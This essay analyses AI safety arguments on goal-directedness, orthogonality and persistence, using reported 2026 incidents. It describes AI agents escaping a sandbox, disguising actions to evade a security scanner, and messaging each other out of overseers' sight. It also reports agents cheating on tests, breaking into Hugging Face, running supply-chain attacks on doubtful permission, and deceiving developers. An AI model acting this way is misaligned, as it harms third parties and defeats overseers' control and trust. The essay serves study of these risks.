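chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If we group Predictors by how well they would do on the training objective, R is the largest fraction of any group that would be dangerous before any training. C is the largest factor by which training could increase the dangerous fraction of a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

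The proof doesn't supply those numbers. The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the Predictor misses the danger in all 20 separate checks, with a 10% chance of missing it each time. If the misses are independent, the chance of 20 misses is one in 100 billion billion. But if a single blind spot could cause all 20, the chance might be close to 10%. An appendix to the paper acknowledges a version of this problem, which is that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors have little effect on a Predictor's training score.

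The case for a small C is that training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors, so any increase would have to come from accidental correlations. That is plausible but still an assumption. The paper suggests testing it by checking whether quantities visible during training, such as the size of the adjustments, can be used to identify Predictors that are dangerous in some substitute sense.

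The result also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or harm that a single wrong prediction could cause, such as wrecking a company's files. It applies to a single Predictor, and the paper leaves open what happens when several interact. The paper sets out requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but doesn't give a complete method for carrying it out.

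The later work has made the proposal much more precise, and it gives a reason to think that a powerful predictor needn't develop goals of its own. It doesn't show that the assumptions hold for a real system. *AI Safety* treats the Predictor as a safeguard to be backed up by several others that are at least partly independent of it. That seems right, because the design's guarantee depends on conditions nobody has yet established at scale.

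### Telling real goals from apparent ones

Anyone who wants to remove a system's goals needs a way to find out whether it has any. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, proposes criteria and tests for this. It places goal-directedness on a continuum from simple physical systems through living things to language models and robots. The tests are meant to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with a mechanism that stores information about a goal and keeps it stable. They involve deliberately changing something and seeing what happens, because watching a system succeed doesn't reveal why it succeeded.

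Suppose someone moves the lease to another room and tells one of the office agents. An agent that has only learned a routine will keep trying the old door, while one that is tracking the lease will go to the new room. Then suppose someone replaces "lease" with "invoice" in the agent's instructions. If the agent switches smoothly, the goal was probably stored in the instructions, where people can edit it. If it keeps finding clever new ways to get the lease, something inside the model is probably maintaining the goal. That would be more worrying than the small models that kept doing an old task, apparently out of habit.

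Failure is harder to interpret, because an agent that never reaches the lease may not be pursuing it or may be bad at finding things. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore tests behaviour and also examines the model's internal representations. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully.

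*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that any such test can be fully objective, because someone can always describe a goal in more detail, so the same behaviour fits more than one goal. The any-means agent might want the lease, or it might want the lease without anyone finding out how it got it. Both goals lead it to send the same message to the cleaner. Looking inside the model doesn't remove the problem, since the tester still has to decide which description to look for. An intervention could help in this case, because the two goals lead to different behaviour when the manager asks how the agent got through the door, but a tester would have to think of the second goal before knowing to ask.

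## Whether the existential risk argument uses two meanings of intelligence

Anyone who thinks the danger lies in combining great ability with a harmful goal has to show that one system could have both. The best-known argument for existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out, tries to show this. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that it fails because the word "intelligence" changes meaning halfway through.

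They reduce the argument to two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If both are true, a system that nobody can control might have a goal that leads to human extinction.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim requires general intelligence, since a machine that excelled only at chess wouldn't escape human control. The orthogonality thesis requires instrumental intelligence, because skill at finding means can serve any end. An argument that switches meanings like this is invalid even if its premises are true.

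An obvious reply is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then cover only part of a superintelligence's abilities. Its instrumental intelligence could serve any goal, but its other abilities might lead it to reject some goals.

### Using one meaning for both premises

The argument would be valid if "intelligence" had the same meaning throughout, so Müller and Cannon test it with each meaning. If "intelligence" means general intelligence, they doubt the orthogonality thesis. A person brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether this was worth doing, and stop. An intellect far better than ours in nearly every domain should be able to do the same.

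Müller and Cannon list four ways to resist this conclusion. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, might be able to but not do it, might reflect but never revise a goal, or might revise a goal but not act on the new one. Müller and Cannon reject all four because people sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that some intelligent agents do so, but the risk argument requires only one powerful system that doesn't.

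Müller and Cannon doubt the singularity claim if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. Programs that play chess and Go at a superhuman level already exist and threaten nobody, because they have no information about anything beyond the board. Müller and Cannon call what a system treats as relevant to its problem its "frame". A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may decide to lose the battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a small child can also step outside the frame and let the child win, because the point is to enjoy the game.

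In the usual stories of AI catastrophe, a chess computer works out that it needs electricity, or that it could win more easily by killing its opponents. To do so, it must reason about things outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can reason that broadly would not also consider whether winning at chess matters.

### The Go player's thoughts

To make the point concrete, they imagine a hugely improved version of the Go program AlphaGo that has instrumental superintelligence. On the standard picture, four thoughts are within its reach:

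- It could win by bribing its opponent, so it will rob a bank.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- Dominating the world would improve its chances.
- So would killing all humans, so it should do that.

Ten others are supposedly out of reach:

- Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery.
- It is responsible for what it does.
- World domination would mean suppressing others, which may involve suffering and violated rights.
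- Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal.
- Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal.
- Stabbing a person hurts them, so it should avoid doing that, other things being equal.
- Some things matter more than its winning at Go.
- Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones.
- Some goals are better than others.
- The most overall utility is better than the least.

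Müller and Cannon find the line between the two lists arbitrary. They conclude that any kind of intelligence broad enough to threaten humanity would also allow ethical reflection.

A few of the thoughts seem to be in the wrong list. A machine planning to dominate the world would need to predict that people would suffer and resist. It would also have a practical reason to want consistent goals, since an agent with conflicting goals may undo its own work. But most of the sorting follows a clear principle. The first four thoughts are about what would help the machine win, and most of the other ten are about what is worth wanting. A machine built to win has a reason to look for thoughts of the first kind. The rest of the dispute is about whether it would also arrive at thoughts of the second kind and care about them.

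### Häggström's reply

Häggström, a mathematician, answered within months that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental. He includes even ethical reasoning, since a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, might use it to predict or persuade people.

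He rejects the first of the four possibilities because ethics is a domain of interest, and a superintelligence would by definition be good at it. He rejects the fourth because in AI research a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. On the second, he is unsure how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal. People seem to do this more than other animals, which might suggest that a cleverer system would do it even more, but he thinks the answer may depend on the system's design.

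His main answer concerns the third possibility, that an agent would reflect on its goals but not revise them. Suppose the paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs some standard of "better", and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. At 100 paperclips a day, it will make 1,000 in ten days if it keeps its goal but only 100 if it switches after the first day, so it keeps its goal.

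Goal integrity is the subgoal of keeping one's final goal intact. It is usually listed among the instrumentally convergent subgoals because almost any final goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps pursuing it.

Häggström allows exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser counts the paperclips under each option and rewrites its goal. (Under one newer and controversial theory of rational choice, it might refuse, because an agent that never gives in is a poor target for blackmail.)

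Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) collected more cases like this in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* and distinguished two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal, whatever the environment. In the weak version, more or less any such pair is compatible in at least one environment. Their exceptions refute the strong version but not the weak one. The risk argument depends on a claim between the two, because a paperclip maximiser that could keep its goal only in some exotic environment would not threaten people in this one.

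### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute goal integrity, arguing that an agent can drop its goal without failing to fit means to ends. Suppose Marian intends to paint a wall blue over two days, but will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays half painted. On the second day she isn't neglecting her goal, because she no longer has it. They conclude that she never fails to take a required step towards a goal she has.

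A critic commenting on Southan's post about the paper slightly simplified this example from one in the paper. The critic thinks Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows her decision will prevent one. The critic seems right about goals of this kind, because wanting a blue wall is different from wanting to satisfy whatever goal she has tomorrow.

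Another commenter pointed out that the two kinds of agent would behave very differently. A maximiser that scores every future day by today's goal gets 1,000 for keeping that goal and 100 for switching. If it instead scores each day by the goal it will have on that day, making 100 paperclips and then preserving 900 units of ecosystem also scores 1,000, so it has no reason to protect its goal. It would do best to give itself a trivially easy goal, which nobody wants a useful machine to do.

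Southan describes the paper as making a narrow claim, that instrumental rationality alone doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. He finds it plausible that AI systems will keep their goals for other reasons, such as resembling humans in how they care about things. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to give goal integrity some support. Even when he assumes that an agent's basic desires are picked at random, he finds a bias towards preserving them. This bias is weaker than a requirement, but it may be enough to support the risk argument.

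### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström also thinks the two lists of thoughts mix two meanings of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. Every thought on both lists must be weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider them all.

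Strong accessibility is different, because intelligence also helps an agent avoid false beliefs, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström argues that for an agent whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing all humans left the number of wins unchanged, the killing would have zero utility. The claim that it has negative utility would then be false by the agent's standard, so an agent that reasons well would not reach it.

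This depends on reading "utility" and "better" relative to the machine's goal. Häggström expects readers to object, so he tries readings that don't depend on the goal. For example, the claim might mean that killing all humans would break more of the Ten Commandments, or that it would leave the world with a lower balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine could work out that such a claim was true, but its goal would still concern only Go.

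He even suggests that people's readiness to change their goals may show confusion about what they want rather than greater intelligence. His closest human comparison for the single-minded machine is a drug addict who robs his old mother to pay for the next dose. The addict can presumably see that this is wrong. But the comparison settles little, because many people would say that the addict has lost the ability to act on his own better judgement, and a superintelligence may not share this defect.

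The two philosophers faced similar objections when they discussed their paper with readers online. Several readers said that the orthogonality thesis lets an agent consider anything, and denies only that the agent must be moved by what it concludes. The philosophers replied that, as their paper interprets the thesis, it rules out even considering such questions. That interpretation reads a lot into a sentence that mentions only intelligence and final goals. They had meant the first premise to say that superintelligent AI would definitely escape control, but they agreed that the argument might work with a weaker premise.

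### The part moral realism plays

So far, the machine's only standard for judging what to do has been its own goal. If moral realism is true, there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's goals, and a sufficiently able reasoner might discover them. It could then have a reason to stop making paperclips, and no number of paperclips would outweigh that reason.

Häggström points out that moral realism would threaten his reasoning about goal integrity only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could also learn the moral facts, and knowing them compelled it to act on them. This last condition is a strong form of what philosophers call moral internalism. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true, but admits that if it were, most of his reasoning would fail. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that some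 other goal was worthier and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He now concedes this answer is a little circular, because it assumes a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of that kind.

The idea that intelligence brings moral insight has some support. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis, though Werner Heisenberg was a striking exception. Some specialists also favor moral realism and internalism. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of those who work on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists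 are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

But Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong and not mind being cruel. Internalists don't deny this, but they say she isn't sincerely judging cruelty to be wrong, because a sincere moral judgement would move her. Similarly, if a machine called killing wrong and then killed everyone, internalists could say that it never made a genuine moral judgement.

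Someone could answer that ethics is a domain of interest, so a machine that can't make genuine moral judgements isn't fully superintelligent. That would save the claim that superintelligence is necessarily moral, but the machine could still be dangerous, because it could be better than people at engineering, strategy and persuasion. Dung notes in passing that superiority in some strategically important domains might be enough to overpower humanity. If so, the singularity claim doesn't require intelligence that covers ethics, and much of the conflict between the two premises disappears.

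Acting on moral facts might not be good for people anyway. Häggström recalls Bostrom's scenario in which morality requires maximizing pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this would convert matter into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure, and human brains would be a wasteful use of matter. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure. Müller and Cannon also accept that human extinction might be the ethically best outcome, though they think calling it a "risk" would then make little sense.

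Häggström treats the Tall Order as one more uncertainty. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 10% if the Tall Order were false and zero if it were true, then a 30% chance that it is true would lower the overall risk to 7%. He thinks the risk is still well worth worrying about, and puts it somewhere around 10% over the next century.

### Whether some abilities require some goals

Dung also says that to refute the orthogonality thesis, a critic would have to show that a system can't have, or can't learn, certain problem-solving abilities unless it has certain final goals. Showing that clever systems understand ethics wouldn't be enough.

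*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Organisms evolved to perceive and learn what they needed to survive and flourish, so their intelligence has always served particular ends. This is a good reason to doubt that goals and abilities develop independently in animals. But a wolf's intelligence also comes with values, and those values lead it to kill sheep. Even if intelligence always comes with some values, those values needn't be safe for people.

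The forum essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* reaches a similar point from the other direction, arguing that among agents that compete and improve themselves, goals that favour intelligence and keeping options open will tend to win out. Goals would then drift towards pursuing intelligence itself, and away from both paperclips and human morality. Häggström allows for this, suggesting that changing goals might settle at many points, a few, or only one. Developers would then have to make sure that a system started out heading for a tolerable one.

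Dung's evidence for orthogonality comes from reinforcement learning, where designers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward, however silly. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle forever collecting points because the designers rewarded points rather than finishing. He leaves open whether almost any reward could also train the broad real-world ability of a superintelligence, and whether the evidence applies to systems trained in other ways. The second question matters because language models first learn by predicting human text. Such a model may not have one fixed final goal to preserve, so goal integrity may not apply to it.

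Müller and Cannon's argument still shows that the standard argument is missing a premise: that a system can be broadly intelligent, and able to question its goal, without this leading it to adopt a harmless one. Häggström and Dung make that claim plausible, but nobody has proved it, and it doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis alone. People who expect a smart enough AI to work out the right morality also need to argue for this instead of assuming it. *General purpose intelligence*, an earlier defence of orthogonality, makes this point. Müller and Cannon point to human reflection, which shows that a change of goal is possible but not that it is likely or would be an improvement.

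Orthogonality alone also does not show that most goals would be dangerous. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin grants that an intelligent agent could in principle have any goal, but argues that concluding it would have alarming subgoals still requires an account of what it means to promote a goal.

### What follows for an agent that never questions its goal

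Müller and Cannon concede at the end that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design it or use it badly, and perhaps even a catastrophe, meaning very large and lasting harm that may stop short of extinction. They say this is not the existential risk in the standard argument, because it wouldn't come from general superintelligence or a singularity. The explanation in the online discussion was that a purely instrumental system would be very limited. A system would need a lot of generality to threaten everyone, and a system that general should also be able to question its goal.

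The any-means agent from the records room falls within the concession. It could also widen its frame from the lock to the cleaner without asking whether a lease was worth lying for. Müller and Cannon themselves describe a continuum from strictly instrumental intelligence to unlimited reflection on goals, and allow that a design in the middle may be possible. They need to explain why no design in the middle could be general enough to threaten everyone, but they don't.

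Existing AI agents already seem able to know a rule without being motivated to follow it. In most of the violations that Lee and colleagues checked in their simulated offices, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Office rules are very different from moral truths, and none of the models was superintelligent. But in those cases the rule was accessible to the agent in both of Häggström's senses.

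An agent that never reflects on its goal is in one way easier to deal with than the paperclip maximiser. It doesn't foresee that someone might change its goal, so it has no reason to prevent the change in advance. But it also can't reason its way out of a bad goal. Nobody could bargain with it the way the stronger AI bargained with the maximiser, because it would never consider the consequences of adopting a new goal.

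The dispute also affects how developers might try to fix such an agent. If broad intelligence tends to bring reflection, and reflection tends to improve goals, then making the any-means agent more intelligent might eventually make it honest. If Häggström and Dung are right, a more intelligent version would understand better why the lie was wrong but would still lie, and more convincingly. Developers who want it to weigh the lie against the lease would have to make it care about lying, because greater intelligence wouldn't.

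## Whether persistence can make up for missing ability

More persistence might make an agent that will use any means to reach its goal as effective as a more intelligent one, but only if it has some chance of succeeding on a single attempt. Even if that chance is small, the agent can usually succeed by trying enough times.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore

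1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is 1%, the agent has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. Someone who saw only the finished job might think the agent was good at it. If *p* is zero, the chance of success stays zero however many times the agent tries.

So persistence multiplies ability but can't replace it. If *p* falls tenfold, the agent needs about ten times as many attempts to compensate. For an even chance of success, it needs about 69 attempts when *p* is 1%, 690 when *p* is 0.1%, and 69,000 when *p* is 0.001%. Software might make that many attempts, even though no office worker would.

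Real attempts are rarely independent, because an agent that misunderstood something the first time will probably misunderstand it again. Suppose *p* is 2% for half of all tasks and zero for the other half. The average chance of success on a first attempt is still 1%, but after 300 attempts the agent solves only about 50% of tasks instead of 95%. It has solved nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so another 300 attempts would change almost nothing.

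The agent can't tell which half a task belongs to, but each failure makes it less likely that the task is solvable. In this example, the probability falls from 50% to about 12% after 100 failures and to about 0.2% after 300. Most people would have stopped by then, but training that rewards only success still favours continuing.

Persistence helps much more when an agent can keep partial progress. If a lock with a four-digit code clicks whenever a digit is right, an agent can open it in at most 40 attempts instead of 10,000. If a plan has ten steps, each with a 10% chance of working, an agent that has to start again after every failure needs ten billion attempts at the whole plan on average, while one that keeps each completed step needs about 100 attempts at single steps. The second agent could therefore look far more capable than it is.

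Persistence helps much less when someone is watching and can shut the agent down. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 1% chance of getting the agent shut down, its overall chance of success is 50%, even if it never stops trying. This falls to about 17% if the risk of shutdown is 5% per attempt, and rises to about 91% if the risk is 0.1%.

Dropping a constraint helps in a different way, by adding routes for which *p* isn't zero. At the records room, trying the locked handle never works, and writing to the absent clerk rarely works before morning, but the deceptive message to the cleaner probably works the first time. An agent of modest ability that will lie can therefore beat a more capable one that won't, even if it is no more persistent. Any test of persistence has to separate the advantage of trying longer from the advantage of having fewer constraints.

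### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that kept trying where earlier ones had stopped. At first, this looks like a direct test of whether persistence can make up for missing ability. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had already disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it took actions that OpenAI's usual tests hadn't revealed, and OpenAI suspended access to it.

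In one case, OpenAI gave a model a task from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for computer code. Its sandbox, an isolated environment, was meant to prevent this, but the model spent about an hour finding a weakness that let it out. Earlier models found no such weakness and gave up on that part of the task.

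OpenAI attributes the difference to persistence, and the hour of searching supports that, but the new model was also more capable. Forcing an earlier model to continue for an hour might have produced the same result if each idea it tried had a 1% chance of finding the weakness, but it would have made no difference if the model couldn't have recognised the weakness at all. OpenAI doesn't report trying this.

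Some of the failures may also come from forgetting a rule rather than being determined to break it. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that behaved well for longer. Forgetting can't explain every case, though. When a security scanner blocked the model from reaching other systems' private solutions, the model disguised what it was doing and told the user that this was to get past the scanner.

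A longer run also gives a model more opportunities to do something wrong. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of breaking a limit at each step. It will break a limit in about 2% of 20-step runs and about 86% of 2,000-step runs, even though the chance at each step is the same. OpenAI makes the same point without numbers. A company that compared only the percentages of runs with a broken limit might conclude that the model in the longer runs had weaker constraints.

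OpenAI later restored limited access after training the model further and adding a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause it. It reports no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks that followed. This suggests that a model can work for a long time and still respect limits, but OpenAI changed the model and its supervision together, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

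### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved persistence on a much larger scale. Commentators have used it to support both alarm and reassurance. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tests of hacking ability. Each test requires an agent to exploit a particular software weakness to obtain a secret string called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tests, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other.

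In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' own messages to reconstruct what followed. Two of the researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents discovered an unauthorised way to leave messages for each other and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly because they hoped to learn how to pass their tests.

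The agents found working login details on 10 July and got into Hugging Face's systems the next day. According to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. Agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network before the company's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July.

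None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents had already obtained their flags by cheating, but they wrongly believed the test would reject those flags. Days of further work didn't correct the mistake, so persistence did little here to make up for missing ability. An agent that understood the scoring better could have stopped much earlier and done less damage.

Persistence helped more with the break-in itself. If each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one does is about 70%. Because the agents shared what they found, a single success was enough for all of them. Once one agent had reproduced another's method, hundreds switched to the attack, which soon involved over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during this period.

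The message board also let the agents keep partial progress. One agent had concluded that its task was impossible, and it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. So persistence seems to have made up for some missing ability, but only because there were many agents and they could communicate. Without the board, the agents would have spent much of their time repeating each other's first steps.

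Other conditions make it hard to say how much persistence mattered. OpenAI was trying to measure what its models could do, so it ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Nearly all the rest were copies of an internal model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to Sol. This imbalance depends partly on how many copies of each model OpenAI launched, and models of similar size can differ in ability, so it is not clear evidence that the more persistent of two similar models did the harm.

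Many of the tests were also impossible or nearly so. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tests (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tests that agents discussed on the board during the attack. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. However many times it tried, an agent given one of these could succeed only by breaking the rules. The incident is therefore weaker evidence of what equally persistent agents would do with tasks they could complete.

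OpenAI adds that the agents mainly responsible had used an "incredibly large amount of reasoning effort", and that some agents turned to riskier strategies as they used more. Comparing agents that run the same model holds most of their ability fixed, but an impossible task could cause both the long effort and the risky strategies. Training may also have contributed, since OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model, and that the training had rewarded it.

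OpenAI later ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison, a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and harness from the public ChatGPT product. This is strong evidence that the limits around a model matter even when its ability stays the same. However, the result comes only from OpenAI, and a different harness may also change how soon a model stops. A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough for a large launch. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise try something of this kind, the reduction would lower the number from 1,000 to ten.

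Some agents read the message board, called the attack unethical and left. They had about the same ability as the agents that stayed, so ability alone didn't determine which agents joined.

The outside investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents running Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded how the behaviour had developed in training. They also couldn't run the internal model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. So they couldn't check whether it would still look for a way out if given a solvable test or a smaller budget.

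### AISI's comparison of two models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, put several OpenAI models through a simulated security test in September 2026. It recorded how often they carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. The targets were outside the scope of the test, and nobody had asked for the attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off for the test.

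To complete an attack, a model has to attempt it and then succeed. Very different combinations of attempt rate and success rate would produce AISI's figures, as this table shows. The numbers in its two middle columns are invented.

| Possible explanation | Runs with an attempt | Success when it tries | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal propensity: Astra | 30% | 97.3% | 29.2% |
| Equal propensity: Sol | 30% | 21% | 6.3% |
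| Equal ability: Astra | 58.4% | 50% | 29.2% |
| Equal ability: Sol | 12.6% | 50% | 6.3% |

Both explanations are probably partly right. AISI also found that Astra took various unauthorised actions more often than the older models did, including deceiving simulated developers. This suggests that the models differ in propensity, because lying to someone takes less skill than completing an attack.

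But the two models do differ in ability. AISI later tested them on its hardest simulated company network, where an agent has to gain control of the research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, and Sol never did.

Those results also show that ability can replace persistence. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. AISI says both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier simulated networks. The times might be much longer against a real company, because the network had no human defenders and a configuration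 error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Sol's failures are harder to interpret. A model with a 22% chance of success would still fail 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, so a dozen failures wouldn't distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that needs more attempts. AISI found in *More compute, more capability* that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Some apparent inability is therefore due only to a low compute limit, but the results don't show how much of Sol's is.

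Persistence alone also doesn't explain Astra's behaviour in the supply-chain test. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If persistence means continuing instead of stopping or asking, Astra was in one respect the least persistent of the three, and its weakness was in what it accepted as permission. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

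AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. A model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently than it would in a real network, and may be more willing to attack if it thinks nobody can get hurt.

OpenAI, by contrast, says its own evaluations show that Astra is less likely than Sol overall to violate security and safety restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, reports that one of OpenAI's simulations recorded 34 serious violations for Astra over 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. Both OpenAI's and AISI's results could be right, since Astra may behave better across a wide range of tasks but worse in the situation AISI built, which drew on earlier incidents. Like intelligence, a model's propensity to ignore limits may not be a single quantity.

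Other AISI results suggest that this propensity doesn't simply rise with ability. In July 2026, The Decoder reported how often five models cheated in AISI's hacking tests. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. Among Anthropic's, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. GPT-5.4, the oldest of the OpenAI models, had the highest rate. But the differences between models from the same company are small, and GPT-5.4's rate, based on 475 runs, has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

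Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, did worse in a different test. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models with access to the real internet, and agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and Sol took the other two. IT Brief UK reports that AISI attributed the behaviour to an agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective. That may well be right, but AISI offered the explanation after the event and didn't test it by running the same model with less persistence.

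### Measuring goal-directedness apart from ability

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), whose first author is Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, offers a way to separate effort from ability. Its score is

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

A score of 1 means that a model makes full use of its ability, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than chance. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly wrong. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm, and a model that measures well could reach 18 cm but stops measuring early and gets 17 cm. It gains 2 of the possible 3 cm over chance, so it scores about 0.67. A model that measures badly and can reach only 16.5 cm scores 1 if it reaches that height,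 even though its tower is shorter.

It is hard to find out what a model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and his co-authors asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured equally well during the larger task. They did the same for other skills, such as thinking of possible arrangements and carrying out a plan despite interruptions from random errors and irrelevant Wikipedia passages.

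In tests in early 2025, most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and went ahead, although its output included a note that it should probably take more measurements. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a tower to specification, but did no better than the other models when building was the last stage of a longer task.

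The researchers also tested persistence directly by asking each model to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower fell down once it reached a certain height, and the model could then rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, models with higher goal-directedness scores were more willing to rebuild. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across the main tasks, so the score seems to capture something fairly stable about a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough to bring out its full ability.

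In these tests, the models' goal-directedness was not strongly related to their ability. This is some evidence against Nate Soares's claim that ability at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same. It is weak because the tasks were short and used at most five blocks, apart from the falling tower. The models are also old, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their own actions.

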